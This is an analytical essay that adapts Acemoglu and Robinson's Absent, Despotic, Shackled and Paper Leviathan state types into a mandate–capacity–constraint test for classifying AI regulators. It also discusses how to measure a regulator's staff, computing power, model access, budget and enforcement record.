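# Despotic, Paper and Shackled AI Regulators: Applying Acemoglu and Robinson's Types of State

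## The four types of state in Acemoglu and Robinson

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson classify states by how much the state can do and how far its people can control what it does. *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), their book for general readers, presents three types together, the Absent, Despotic and Shackled Leviathans, and covers a fourth, the Paper Leviathan, in a later chapter.

"Leviathan" is Thomas Hobbes's word for the state. Hobbes wrote during the English Civil War of the 1640s and held that people without a common power over them live in a war of all against all. He thought any state strong enough to end that war would do, whether a monarch or an assembly ran it. Acemoglu and Robinson agree that liberty needs a state. They take their idea of liberty from the philosopher Philip Pettit and define it as the absence of dominance, which means that nobody lives at the mercy of somebody else's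 whim. They differ from Hobbes because they think a government can dominate people, just as a gang at a roadblock can.

Acemoglu and Robinson define capacity as a state's ability to achieve its objectives, such as enforcing laws, collecting taxes, building roads or waging war. Capacity depends above all on having officials with the means and motivation to do the work. Tax revenue, the usual rough measure of capacity, ranges from close to 50% of national income in western and northern Europe to less than 10% in many countries of sub-Saharan Africa.

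### Two axes

Acemoglu and Robinson draw the types on a diagram. The vertical axis is the power of the state, which combines the strength of political and economic elites with the capacity of state institutions. The horizontal axis is the power of society, meaning how well ordinary people can act together, through their norms, associations and institutions, and restrain anyone who tries to rule over them. These groupings are crude, since elites fight among themselves and so do citizens, and Acemoglu and Robinson call them a huge simplification.

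When society is much stronger than the state, the result is an Absent Leviathan. The purest cases are stateless peoples, but the book also includes modern Lebanon, which has a seat at the United Nations and ambassadors abroad. A 1943 pact divides state offices among Lebanon's religious communities according to a 1932 census. There has been no census since, because nobody wants to learn what a new one would show. Each community can block the others. Parliament met 21 times between the election of June 2009 and 2014. When the country's main landfill shut in July 2015, the government had no alternative site, so rubbish piled up in Beirut. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that the communities keep the state weak on purpose, because each fears that another would capture a strong one.

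A Despotic Leviathan has capacity, and society has no means of influencing how the state uses it. This lack of influence defines the type, and repression is a consequence. Acemoglu and Robinson's main example is China, where the state sends people to camps because it can do so without answering to society. Their starkest illustration is the famine of the Great Leap Forward. In the autumn of 1959 the Huaidian commune harvested 5.955 million kilos of grain, a fairly ordinary crop. The Communist Party had decided to take 6 million, and a state without capacity could not have emptied the granaries so thoroughly. By the following June a third of the commune's people were dead.

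The United States is Acemoglu and Robinson's example of a Shackled Leviathan, in which state and society are both strong. The federal government has a large bureaucracy, the world's most powerful military and extensive information about its citizens, but mostly does not use these against them. Acemoglu and Robinson credit the Constitution only partly for this restraint. James Madison conceded the Bill of Rights because much of the public distrusted the new federal government and pressed for protection, and they think written guarantees are worth little without people who will complain, demonstrate and vote governments out. A Shackled Leviathan can still be unjust. The founding bargain applied the Bill of Rights only to federal laws, which left the states free to abuse black Americans for generations.

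Shackled states occupy a band up the middle of the diagram, the "narrow corridor" of the title, where state and society are roughly matched. The band does not reach the bottom-left corner, where both are weak. In the book's outline, a Paper Leviathan may behave like a despot but lacks a despot's capacity. Acemoglu and Robinson have worked out the case of Colombia in most detail. It makes more sense after the theory, because the theory has trouble accommodating it.

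### The contest between elites and society

In *Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2023) formalise the diagram as a game between the elite, who control the state, and society, which is everyone else in so far as they can organise. Each side has a stock of capacity between 0 and 1. The elite's stock is state capacity, *s*, and society's is its capacity for collective action, *x*. In each period both sides choose how much to invest in their capacity, which wears away at a constant rate δ, so a side must invest exactly δ to keep its capacity unchanged.

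Investing costs more the more one does of it, and it costs extra for a side that is starting from a low base. Each side has a threshold γ, and for an investment of size *i*:

- above the threshold, the cost is *c(i)*;
- at or below it, the cost is *c(i)* + (γ − current capacity) × *i*.

A side with no capacity therefore faces a surcharge of γ on every unit it builds, and the surcharge falls to zero as its capacity approaches the threshold. This represents the difficulty of starting to build capacity. Britain had to train, pay, post around the country and supervise excise staff before the excise could work well, and further taxes were then cheaper to add. Popular movements face the same difficulty when they build their first organisations.

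Then the two sides fight over the economy's income, and the winner takes all of it. The elite wins if

*s* ≥ *x* + σ

where σ stands for luck, a random number centred on zero, with small values likelier than large ones. The elite's chance of winning is then *H(s − x)*, where *H* is the cumulative distribution of σ. What one more unit of capacity adds to that chance is the density, *h(s − x)*.

Most of what follows comes from the shape of *h*. It peaks where the two capacities are equal, because a little more strength may decide a close contest. It falls as the gap widens, because luck rarely overturns a large lead. It is also symmetric, so at any moment both sides get the same return from a further unit. In Acemoglu and Robinson's simulation, the return drops to half its peak when the gap is half the scale, and to zero when the gap is the full scale.

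Each side invests up to the point where this return equals the marginal cost. Three outcomes are stable, in the sense that a polity near one of them moves towards it:

| Outcome in the 2023 model | Corresponding type in the 2019 book | Society's capacity (*x*) | State capacity (*s*) | Historical case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusive | Shackled | 1 | 1 | Switzerland |
| Despotic | Despotic | 0 | between γ and 1 | Prussia |
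| Weak | Absent | between γ and 1 | 0 | Montenegro |

If state and society start with nearly equal capacity, the return to capacity is close to its peak and exceeds the cost of keeping capacity constant, so both build more. Because neither gains a large lead, the return stays high, and both keep building until they reach maximum capacity.

If the elite starts well ahead, the return to investment is low for both sides, and society also faces the surcharge if it is below its threshold. Society stops investing, and its capacity decays to zero. The elite builds capacity only up to the level, below 1, at which the return *h(s)* has fallen to *c′(δ)*, the marginal cost of offsetting depreciation. Without a rival, it has no reason to build further, so the despotic state ends up with less capacity than the inclusive one.

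Society could in principle start building power again from zero. It faces the same return as the elite, *h(s)*, but its first unit of investment costs *c′(0)* + γ, which Acemoglu and Robinson assume is more than the elite's upkeep cost. Society's power therefore stays at zero. In the weak state the positions are reversed, with society dominant and the elite unable to start building power.

Two polities that start close together but on opposite sides of a boundary between regions will diverge permanently, even without large differences in geography or culture. The same push towards a stronger state can move one country into the inclusive region and another out of it. Economic growth does not move a despotic state back towards the middle, which is why Acemoglu and Robinson distrust forecasts that China will become democratic as it becomes rich.

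Some of this depends on modelling choices. The basic version fixes the size of the prize, which shows that rivalry alone can produce the three outcomes, even without counting the useful things that states and citizens' groups do; an appendix relaxes the assumption. Patience matters more, because when the players look ahead and care enough about the future, the despotic and weak outcomes vanish and every starting point leads to the inclusive state. All three outcomes occur only if the players are fairly impatient. Acemoglu and Robinson find such impatience plausible for rulers whose line may die out or whose state may lose a war. They may be right, but the model's need for impatience means that the despotic trap is partly a result of short horizons.

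The historical evidence comes from three places that had much in common around 1600. Brandenburg-Prussia and the Swiss cantons both had institutions from the Holy Roman Empire, including representative assemblies. In the cantons, the assemblies and a habit of collective oath-taking were strong enough to shut out judges who had bought their office. In Prussia, the ruler, Frederick William, obtained a grant of 530,000 thalers in 1653 and the right to collect it himself. He used the money to build a bureaucracy, and within a few years he was taxing without the assemblies' consent and arresting their leaders. Montenegro resembled Switzerland in its mountains, herding and clans, but it had inherited no central government. When its prince tried to raise taxes in 1853, the clans revolted, and a member of one clan assassinated him in 1860.

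The model predicts that Switzerland would end up with more state capacity than militarised Prussia. Acemoglu and Robinson estimate that in 1860 taxes came to about 10% of national income in Switzerland and 5% in Prussia. The Swiss figure is uncertain because central revenue was only about 1.8% of national income, and they could find no historical series for the cantons, which collected most of the taxes. They instead estimated cantonal revenue from the ratio of local to federal taxes in data that begin in 1965. Switzerland would still lead if this estimate were off by a fair amount, but the comparison covers only one pair of countries.

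The book's evidence that China has less capacity than the United States or Scandinavia is more anecdotal and, so far, weaker than the reasoning behind that ranking. It relies on corruption in schooling. For example, officials demanded $4,800 to enrol a child in a free Beijing elementary school, although the government had banned such fees five times since 2005. The repeated bans show that the government lacks control over these fees, but schooling is only one field among many.

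### The Red Queen

*The Narrow Corridor* calls the race between a state and a society of similar strength the Red Queen effect, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to run as fast as possible to stay in the same place. If the state grows and society does not keep pace, the state turns despotic. If the state falls behind, it can no longer settle disputes or enforce the law impartially. If both keep pace, they stay balanced while each becomes far more capable.

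Ancient Athens is the book's first worked example. In 594 BCE the reformer Solon cancelled contracts that had reduced indebted citizens to servitude, which let them back into the popular assembly. He also gave state officials a law-enforcement role that had belonged to local chiefs. After a period of tyrants, a popular uprising in 508 BCE brought Cleisthenes to power. He built up a tax system and public services, and opened the governing council to ordinary male citizens, chosen by lot. He also put ostracism into law. Once a year the citizens could decide to hold a vote, in which they wrote names on potsherds, and the person named most often had to leave Athens for ten years. They ostracised only fifteen people in some 180 years, but one was Themistocles, the architect of the naval victory over Persia and probably the most powerful man in the city.

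In the model, elites build capacity because a rival is close behind them. The book describes a second mechanism that the model leaves out. In Athens, as Acemoglu and Robinson tell it, citizens also allowed the state to grow, and cooperated with it, because they trusted that they could control it. A country might have one mechanism without the other. The race also needs some room for compromise. If each side sets out to destroy the other, the contest is likely to push the country out of the corridor.

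### Colombia, a Paper Leviathan

The Paper Leviathan, a state that is both feeble and unaccountable, rests on case studies and does not fit any of the 2023 model's three outcomes. In the model, a state without capacity always faces a strong society. If state and society are both weak, they should both grow stronger, because the return to investing in strength is highest when the two are evenly matched. Acemoglu and Robinson assume this return is high enough to cover even the full extra cost of building from a weak position. They also offer a variant in which the inclusive outcome becomes possible only once both sides have passed certain levels, which matches the book's claim that there is no corridor when both are very weak. But in the book, a society in that position faces either despotism or no state at all, rather than a Paper Leviathan.

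The Paper Leviathan is also supposed to be common. Acemoglu (2015), in slides for a lecture in Munich, described most Leviathans as "Paper Leviathans" or stunted. Acemoglu and Robinson (2016), in *Paths to Inclusive Political Institutions*, apply the term to many post-colonial states in Africa and Latin America. They contrast these with "Real Leviathans" such as Rwanda, where local officials kept files on every person, which they say would be unimaginable in Colombia.

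When they wrote in January 2016, Colombia's tax revenue was about 14% of GDP, similar to the share in Egypt, Benin or Ghana. Personal income tax brought in 1%. Because the state relied so much on taxing consumption, the poorest tenth of the population paid 4.5% of their income in tax and the richest tenth 2.8%. Government employees made up 4.7% of the labour force, against an average of 15% in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. In some ministries, half the staff were "provisional" appointees hired outside the normal rules. Laws passed in Bogotá, including a 2011 statute to return stolen land to people displaced by the conflict, often had little effect elsewhere.

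Private armies took over where the state was absent. In 1977 a peasant farmer called Ramón Isaza gathered ten men to fight the FARC, a guerrilla movement. By 2000 his army had six fronts and controlled around 15,000 square kilometres. One front, under his son-in-law, had 250 uniformed men, a staff of tax collectors, a radio station and a written legal code that applied to both its members and civilians. It taxed every landowner and business in its territory and used the money to build hundreds of kilometres of roads, bring electricity to hamlets, pay teachers and set up a health clinic. Isaza later told a magistrate that these forces had provided security at elections in small towns that had no police. This went on for years in full view of the state, along the main road between Bogotá and Medellín, the country's two biggest cities.

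Colombia differs from Lebanon in how the state behaved where it did act. After Álvaro Uribe became president in 2002 with a mandate to intensify the war on the guerrillas, the government offered soldiers financial bonuses and holidays for killing them. Members of the army murdered civilians, dressed the bodies as guerrillas and presented them as combat deaths. Acemoglu and Robinson give a conservative estimate of 1,500 victims and a possible total of 3,000. The bonuses were meant to make the army more effective, but they led to murder because soldiers could fake combat deaths and evidently expected to go unpunished. An Absent Leviathan would have lacked the reach to kill these people, whereas a Shackled one would have had to answer for the killings much sooner.

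Acemoglu and Robinson give two reasons why such a state stays as it is. One is reluctance "from the bottom", society's unwillingness to hand power to a central state for fear that nobody could then control it. They see the same fear among the Tiv, a stateless people of pre-colonial Nigeria, who used accusations of witchcraft to bring down anyone who was becoming too powerful. Colombian law reflected this fear. The constitution of 1863 created an extremely loose federation, and a law of 1867 required the national government to stay neutral if rebels tried to overthrow the government of one of the federal states. As late as 1980 the penal code set three to six years in prison for armed rebellion. When Congress debated a national land-reform institute in the 1960s, one member objected that it would amount to creating "a leviathan".

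They also cite a saying that colonial elites used about orders from Spain, *obedezco pero no cumplo* ("I obey but I do not comply"), as a sign of a wider hostility to authority. Most of this evidence, including the federal bargain, the speeches in Congress and the colonial saying, comes from regional elites defending their own position. Ordinary Colombians may well have shared the distrust, but the case for reluctance "from the bottom" shows local elites resisting national ones more clearly than it shows popular resistance.

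Reluctance "from the top" is the unwillingness of those who run the state to strengthen it, because they benefit from its weakness. Politicians can get votes more easily from a paramilitary commander who controls a district than by winning over its voters one at a time. Elites can seize land in outlying areas where no court will stop them. A weak state also makes society much easier to manage. People who get nothing from the national government organise locally, if at all, and ask for local things, which are easy to grant or deflect. A state that provided real services across the country would give them a common target and a reason to combine. In the 2023 model, the elite always gains from more capacity when its rival is close, but Colombia's leaders have reason to think that building capacity would create the rival.

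In *The Weak State Trap*, Fergusson, Molina and Robinson look for this pattern in Colombian data. They use vote buying to measure clientelism, the trading of favours for political support, and tax evasion to measure state weakness, and find that the two are highly correlated at the micro level. Both practices are also widely acceptable to Colombians. The correlation doesn't show which came first, and in their account neither has to, because a weak state leaves voters dependent on patrons, and politicians who win through patronage gain little from a state that works.

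## From types of state to a test for regulators

Acemoglu and Robinson classify countries and offer no method for classifying a regulator. Applying their types to regulators means adding a question about law, because a regulator gets its objectives from a statute, whereas a state largely sets its own. A public body that works on AI may have no such statute.

### Three questions

The test consists of three questions about a public body and some matter that it might regulate, such as the safety of new AI models:

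1. Mandate: does the law give the body powers and duties over the matter?
2. Capacity: can the body use those powers in practice, given its staff, computing power, access to companies' systems, money and enforcement tools?
3. Constraint: can courts, the legislature, the press or organised citizens correct the body or stop it?

Mandate comes first because capacity means the ability to achieve objectives, so judging capacity requires knowing the objectives. Two inspectors may be enough for a body that publishes an annual survey but far too few for one that has to license every large model. If a body has no mandate, the second question becomes whether it could do the job if the law gave it one. Constraint comes last because the checks a body needs depend on what it can do.

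The capacity question covers every step from finding a problem to acting on it. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, describe a tax department that tried a machine-learning system for spotting bogus firms. The system correctly identified fraudulent firms, and inspections confirmed that these firms did not exist. But the department was slow and inconsistent in following up, because it had no clear process for acting on the system's findings.

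Three yes-or-no questions have eight possible sets of answers:

| Mandate | Capacity | Constraint | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Shackled regulator |
| Yes | Yes | No | Despotic regulator |
| Yes | No | Yes | Paper regulator, with outside checks |
| Yes | No | No | Paper regulator, without outside checks |
| No | Yes | Yes | None of the four |
| No | Yes | No | None of the four, unless the body can force compliance anyway |
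| No | No | Yes | Absent regulator |
| No | No | No | Absent regulator |

The four types cover six of the eight rows, leaving out the body that has capacity but no mandate. Such a body might employ excellent engineers and discover that a model is dangerous, but it could not order anyone to act. AI safety institutes are the obvious candidates, since they can test models but cannot compel developers. Calling such a body "absent" would describe the law correctly but hide the competent testing, and calling it "paper" would be wrong because a paper regulator has legal powers but lacks the means to use them. Unlike an agency, a state with real capacity can usually write the laws it wants, so Acemoglu and Robinson had little need for this category.

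A body without a mandate could still be despotic. For example, a ministry might have no legal power over AI models but control permits or contracts that a developer badly needs. The developer may then obey an instruction that has no basis in law. If no court or legislature can intervene, the ministry carries out its decisions without any effective check.

The paper type covers two rows that Acemoglu and Robinson might well separate. Their Paper Leviathan is both weak and unaccountable, which matches only the row without outside checks. In a democracy, a regulator can easily be weak but thoroughly accountable, because judges can review its decisions even if it rarely makes any. The difference matters when the regulator does act. If it has enough staff for only one big case a year and nobody asks how it chose the case, it can use that case to punish a company that has annoyed the government.

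### One body and one duty

Acemoglu and Robinson's unit is a whole country. For regulators, a better unit is one body's handling of one duty.

A weak agency can belong to a strong state. The United States is the standard example of a Shackled Leviathan, but we cannot tell from the strength of its army whether a particular office in Washington can evaluate a language model. Acemoglu and Robinson call state capacity "multidimensional" and list bureaucratic, legal and fiscal capacity among its parts. They also note that states that formed without society's cooperation can have some kinds of capacity, often including a working administration, even though they cannot sustain the rule of law.

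Capacity can vary just as much inside a single agency. Bullock and colleagues describe how the US Internal Revenue Service handles the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for people on low pay. The agency's software automatically opens audits of people who claim the credit, because their returns are simple enough for a program that follows fixed rules. The program can't handle the complicated returns of the rich. The agency's mandate is to collect the tax that people owe, but it has much more capacity to enforce this against poor people than against rich ones, and an overall grade for the agency would hide that difference.

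In the same way, an AI regulator might be shackled for one duty and paper for another. It may have enough lawyers to check that developers have filed the right documents, and its fines may be open to appeal. The same statute may also require it to examine models for dangerous abilities, even though it employs nobody who knows how. The constraints on it can vary too, if courts review its fines but never see its informal advice to companies.

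Absence is a little different, because it depends on every body that might cover a matter. Before calling a matter's regulator absent, one has to check that no other ministry, agency or state government holds the mandate.

Labelling duties separately lets someone keep dividing them until one fits the label they had in mind. To guard against this, it helps to divide the duties as the statute does, and to label a whole body only when its main duties get the same label.

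### Whether the theory survives the change of scale

It is fair to object that a theory of whole societies can't simply be applied to a single agency. In the 2023 model, elites and society each invest in their own strength and then fight over the income of the entire economy. A regulator can't decide to double its own budget, and it doesn't win that income by defeating the public. Courts and other parts of the same state provide much of the restraint on it, so it is unclear who counts as society. The companies it oversees may be far richer than it is and have their own reasons for wanting it weak, but the model has only two players, and neither is a regulated firm. On this view, the theory doesn't cover agencies, so it lends no authority to calling one "shackled".

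In *Somewhere in the Middle You Can Survive*, a review of *The Narrow Corridor*, Dixit (2021) argues that "state" and "society" need unpacking, so that one can examine the interactions within each as well as between them. This criticism counts both against and in favor of applying the types of state to regulators. If the categories are too coarse even for countries, they are a weak basis for anything smaller. But unpacking the state means looking at its agencies one by one.

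The best reply to the objection is to keep the classification and give up the theory of how states change. It makes sense to ask of any holder of public power whether it can do its job and whether anyone can stop it, and the answers don't depend on the Red Queen effect. Acemoglu and Robinson also judge states largely by what particular offices, such as Britain's excise service, Colombia's ministries or Beijing's schools, manage to do.

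Acemoglu and Robinson have even described a single agency, Colombia's planned land-reform institute, as a "partial" Leviathan. They take up the word from Diego Tovar Concha, a congressman who called the institute a leviathan and argued that a body of that size would naturally lead to the destruction of any ministry that interfered with it. The phrase "Paper Leviathan" was also used earlier for something closer in scale to an agency. The book chapter *Paper Leviathans*, which was in proof by 2012, three years before Acemoglu's Munich slides, compares how Argentina and Spain built up their expert bureaucracies. These are precedents for the vocabulary only and do not show that the theory itself works for agencies.

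This reply is good enough for classifying regulators, as long as nobody uses the labels to make forecasts. In the model, a despotic state stops short of full capacity because it has no rival. An unchecked regulator might stagnate in the same way, or it might keep growing because a government finds it useful, and only evidence about regulators could settle which is right.

### The narrow corridor in writing about AI

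Samuel Hammond applied the corridor to AI in a series of essays, the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023). Hammond starts from the cost of monitoring, since governments can only run what they can monitor. He cites work by the economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso showing that the US federal bureaucracy grew between 1817 and 1905 as railways and telegraph lines made it easier for politicians to supervise distant officials. AI should make monitoring much cheaper again, which could produce an all-seeing state.

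In liberal countries, though, Hammond expects governments to become weaker relative to the rest of society. Constitutional rights stop the state from using the most intrusive monitoring, while private organisations face fewer limits and adopt AI faster. A government losing authority might be tempted to clamp down. Hammond hopes for a third way, in which public institutions adopt AI and drop the functions it makes obsolete.

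A later essay in the Foundation for American Innovation series imagines what happens if the US government hardly adapts. By the mid-2030s, agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission can enforce only "a sliver" of their jurisdictions. Other agencies still inspect farms and workplaces in person but see less and less of what goes on, and consumers come to rely on private safety ratings. These are paper regulators, though the essay doesn't use the term. They have kept their legal powers, and could have kept all their staff, but the economy they supervise has outgrown them. Hammond offers this as informed speculation, so it helps explain how regulators could become paper regulators but isn't evidence that this is happening.

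Bullock and colleagues apply the argument to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of decision. They fear that AGI could push free societies out of the corridor on either side. A state with AGI could watch its citizens far more closely, and as software takes over officials' work, control could pass to the few people who direct the software, leading to a Despotic Leviathan. If individuals and private groups acquire AGI faster than governments do, the state may instead lose its authority and become an Absent Leviathan. Bullock and colleagues trace these effects through officials' individual decisions, the way agencies are organised, and the democratic process that sets agencies' goals.

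One of their examples shows how capacity can grow without anyone planning it. A version of Tesla's driving software rolled slowly through stop signs at empty junctions. Human drivers do this constantly, and police use discretion in enforcing the rule. The software made every instance visible to the US road-safety regulator, and a recall followed in 2022. Bullock and colleagues worry about such complete enforcement because many laws are tolerable only when officials overlook small breaches. In the test's terms, AI had raised the regulator's capacity without a matching increase in constraint.

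They write mostly about governments that use AI, and less about governments that regulate the companies making it. They observe that governments are "not monolithic entities", but they don't classify any agency or use the Paper Leviathan in their argument.

Nobody seems to have sorted AI regulators into the four types. A few searches in English and one in Spanish found no example, though they could have missed one. Two works come fairly close. Risse, in *A Commentary on Why Global AI Governance is Failing Human Rights*, judges whole regulatory regimes by conditions that include whether the regulator can enforce rules on the main developers in practice and whether a real share of frontier AI development takes place in its jurisdiction. Both conditions would fall under capacity in the three-question test. Risse argues that the second matters because a regulator without such development in its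 jurisdiction is always trying to catch up with systems it did not build.

*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) scores national AI policies. Its indicators range from no oversight body, through a body with an unclear or overlapping mandate, to a dedicated body with a defined one, and they also cover resources and independence. Because it scores what a policy sets up, a well-drafted law could do fairly well even if the regulator it creates has no staff. Independence is also different from constraint. It may be good that ministers can't interfere with a regulator, but if courts and legislators can't correct it either, it is on the way to being despotic.

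### Songhori's scores for twelve countries

There would be little point in extending Acemoglu and Robinson's diagram to agencies if placing countries on it were mostly guesswork. In *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models*, Songhori (2026) tested whether language models could place countries on the diagram. Four models, from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba, scored twelve countries decade by decade on two scales from 0 to 10, one for the power of the state and one for the power of society. On the state scale, 0 to 2 means no effective central authority exists, and 9 or 10 means the state can enforce almost anything. For each decade, a model listed the main events and trends, then gave its scores with its earlier ones in view.

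Songhori compared the results with the V-Dem index, which combines the judgements of many country experts. The comparison used a correlation that is 1 when two series rise and fall in the same order and 0 when they are unrelated. For society's power, the correlation was 0.89 in China, 0.87 in France and 0.70 in the United Kingdom. It was slightly negative in the United States, where V-Dem's figure hardly moves, and the median for all twelve countries was about 0.5. Two series that both drift upwards for two centuries will correlate fairly well even if their shorter-term changes differ, so Songhori also compared the changes from one decade to the next. The median for society then fell to about 0.3. For the state's power, the median was 0.14, and the correlation was close to zero in most countries.

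The poor result for the state is partly due to the V-Dem measure Songhori used, which rates the state's authority over its territory. Scores on this measure are near the maximum for any consolidated state, and even for Iran in the 1880s, so they can't reflect the building of a tax system or a civil service. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the models' scores for state power are wrong, but it leaves them without outside support.

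The four models' scores agreed moderately well. Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, was 0.68 for changes in state power. For society, Songhori reports 0.70 in one place and 0.66 in another. By convention, values between 0.67 and 0.8 support only tentative conclusions. Translating the prompts into French, Chinese, Persian, Spanish or Arabic moved the final positions by only a third of a point on average.

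Agreement of this kind could come from shared sources. Songhori accepts that V-Dem is almost certainly in the models' training data. The scoring prompt also names *The Narrow Corridor* and its authors. In the one exchange that Songhori prints in full, about Britain in the 1830s, the model's output includes a remark that Acemoglu and Robinson treat the period as a case of a country inside the corridor, and the prompt that asks for the score then includes this remark. A model that places a country where the book does may be reproducing the book's classification.

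Most countries did land where Songhori expected. The results are least tidy at the weak end of the scale, as these final scores from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 show, with India for comparison:

| Country | Type Songhori expected | Society | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Shackled | 8.0 | 8.5 |
| Colombia | Paper | 6.4 | 5.7 |
| Zambia | Paper | 5.8 | 6.0 |
| Lebanon | Paper | 4.8 | 1.9 |
| Somalia | Absent | 4.6 | 2.6 |
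| DR Congo | Absent | 3.2 | 3.2 |

Songhori counts Zambia as the one misfit because it landed inside the corridor. Multiparty democracy since 1991 and peaceful transfers of power raised its scores from the models, which Songhori considers a defensible reading of its history. But Colombia, Acemoglu and Robinson's main example of a Paper Leviathan, finished less than a point from Zambia, and Songhori counts Colombia as a success. The edges of the corridor in these plots are only illustrative, so there is no cut-off for deciding which of the two verdicts is right.

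On the diagram, Lebanon is much closer to Somalia than to either of the other two paper states. Songhori explains that paper and absent states both sit low on the state axis and differ only in law. A paper state has a constitution and ministries whose orders go unenforced, while an absent state has neither. The diagram measures power, and unenforced laws add none, so the two types can appear at the same point.

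Acemoglu and Robinson draw the line between paper and absent states differently from Songhori. Lebanon has a parliament and ambassadors, which makes it a paper state by Songhori's rule, but *The Narrow Corridor* treats it as an Absent Leviathan because its communities are strong enough to keep the state weak. For regulators, the legal line is more practical. Anyone can look up whether a statute gives an agency a duty, and the remedies differ, since a paper regulator needs staff and money while an absent one needs a law. Even reliable scores for power alone would not distinguish the two.

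## Measuring whether a regulator can use its powers

A regulator's capacity is harder to establish than its legal powers, because the evidence lies in budgets, staff lists, court records and press releases, and much of it comes from the regulator itself.

### Powers on paper

Research on false information online suggests that a regulator's legal powers are a poor guide to its capacity to use them. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (Abbas, Chesterman and Putra, 2026) scores 409 laws, bills and policies on the subject from around the world, using a scale of 0 to 20 for the breadth and severity of their powers. A power to order corrections adds 1 point, a power to order removal 2, fines 3 and imprisonment 5. The rest of the score depends on how many subjects the measure covers.

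These scores had almost no correlation (−0.03) with the World Bank's indicator of government effectiveness. Badly run governments seem to grant powers about as severe as well-run ones do. Abbas and colleagues conclude that formal powers do not by themselves indicate enforcement capacity. The correlation supports this only indirectly, since the indicator covers a whole government and not the body that enforces a particular law. Abbas and colleagues have not yet coded any regulator's staffing, funding or caseload, but hope to do so in 2027.

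The South Korean case is more direct evidence. Police had made about 16 arrests from 793 reported deepfake sexual offences over three years. In the first nine months of 2024, they received 812 reports and caught 387 suspects. South Korea toughened the law only in September 2024, so the new powers can explain little of the rise. The rise coincided with a dedicated police task force and much greater public attention, and the figures don't show how much each contributed.

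For AI law, the most detailed scoring scheme is the one in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, from August 2026. Assessors score a country's official documents from 1 to 5 on many separate points, and three of these concern the regulator directly:

| Score | Oversight body | Independence and authority | Resources and expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | No specified independence or legal authority | No mention |
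| 3 | A body with an unclear, limited or overlapping mandate | Some independence, but limited or unclear powers | Some resources, but too few for the mandate |
| 5 | A dedicated body with a clear mandate over all major areas of AI policy | Strong guarantees of independence, with powers to make rules, investigate and enforce | Substantial long-term funding that nobody can divert, specified expertise, and plans to recruit and keep staff |

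If assessors can't find out whether a provision exists, they leave the item out instead of scoring it 1. The same rule makes sense for capacity, because a missing staff figure doesn't mean the regulator has no staff.

The overall score is nearly useless for finding paper regulators because it gives resources so little weight. Each of the framework's five categories counts for a fifth of the total. The effectiveness category has six criteria, and the institutional capacity criterion has four parts, one of which is resources and expertise. By default, that part makes up 1/5 × 1/6 × 1/4 of the total, or about 0.8%, so raising a country from 1 to 5 on it adds only 0.03 points to an overall score out of 5. A separate criterion, on whether the policy has realistic plans for money, people and technology, accounts for another 3.3%.

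The scores for single items are more useful, though they still cover only what a policy sets up. So far the framework has published example scores only for legal force, on which the EU's AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act get 5 and Singapore's voluntary guidance gets 2. These scores help in assessing a regulator's mandate, but measuring its capacity requires figures on what it actually has and does.

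### What to count

**Technical staff.** The useful measure is the number of full-time-equivalent staff in post who can test a model or judge someone else's test. Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024) explain in *Position* why a regulator needs them at every stage. Technical knowledge helps officials decide which risks deserve attention, turn a phrase such as "high-risk" into criteria companies can apply, and check whether companies comply. Annual reports and budget documents usually give a headcount. They may not list an office inside a larger ministry separately, in which case the best evidence may be job advertisements or ministers' answers to legislators.

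Headcounts overstate a regulator's capacity most when it also promotes the AI industry. An office of 100 people might have 50 who run grants and trade events, 40 who write policy and 10 who can test a model. Counts of approved posts also overstate capacity when many are vacant.

**Computing power.** A regulator's computing power can be measured by the number of hours on AI chips it can use for testing in a year. Few regulators publish this figure, though contracts for cloud services may give some idea of it. National totals are much easier to find but are little help in assessing a regulator. India's public computing portal, for instance, listed more than 38,000 graphics processors by March 2026. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* points out that such counts describe the machines, while the access rules show who can use them. A regulator that tests models on the developer's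 own servers needs fewer chips, but the developer may then be able to watch the tests or cut them off.

**Access to models and documents.** Counting the models a regulator could test is better than counting its access agreements, because an agreement is little use if the model arrives two days before its launch. For each new model, researchers can record whether the regulator could test it before release, whether the regulator had the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or could only send the model questions, and how long the company took to hand over documents. Regulators' test reports and developers' safety reports sometimes give these details.

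The regulator may also not know how many models there are. Reuel and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no method existed for verifying whether someone was training a large model. The EU requires developers to report models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, and without such a method the EU depends heavily on developers' honesty. Reuel and colleagues also found that people without access to a model's internals had few ways of learning what was in its training data.

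**Money.** The relevant figure is the regulator's annual spending on supervision, as planned in its budget and recorded in its audited accounts. Announcements tend to give totals for several years and to combine supervision with support for industry. Singapore's budget measures, for example, committed S$1 billion to AI over five years. That averages S$200 million a year, but it is investment in AI and doesn't show what Singapore spends on oversight. The length of the funding also matters, because a regulator that has to renew its budget every year will struggle to offer specialists permanent jobs.

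**Legal staff.** A regulator needs lawyers who can take a case from the first request for documents to the last appeal. Budgets seldom list these lawyers separately, and a count of all the regulator's lawyers will include many who only draft guidance. Court records may be a better source because they show how many cases the regulator is running at once.

The European Commission's case against the social network X shows how much work one case can take. The Commission opened it in December 2023 under the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms. It then requested more information, ordered X to preserve internal documents and sought access to its technical interfaces. In December 2025 it issued its first decision, which fined X €120 million. X has challenged the decision, so the Commission's lawyers must now defend it while other investigations continue.

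**Completed enforcement.** A record of finished cases is the best single measure of capacity, because a regulator can't finish a case without adequate staff, access, money and lawyers. The record should cover cases opened and closed, how long they took, whether companies obeyed the orders, and how much money the regulator collected. The amount collected, which appears in the regulator's accounts, can be much lower than the fines announced in press releases, because a court may reduce or cancel a fine years later.

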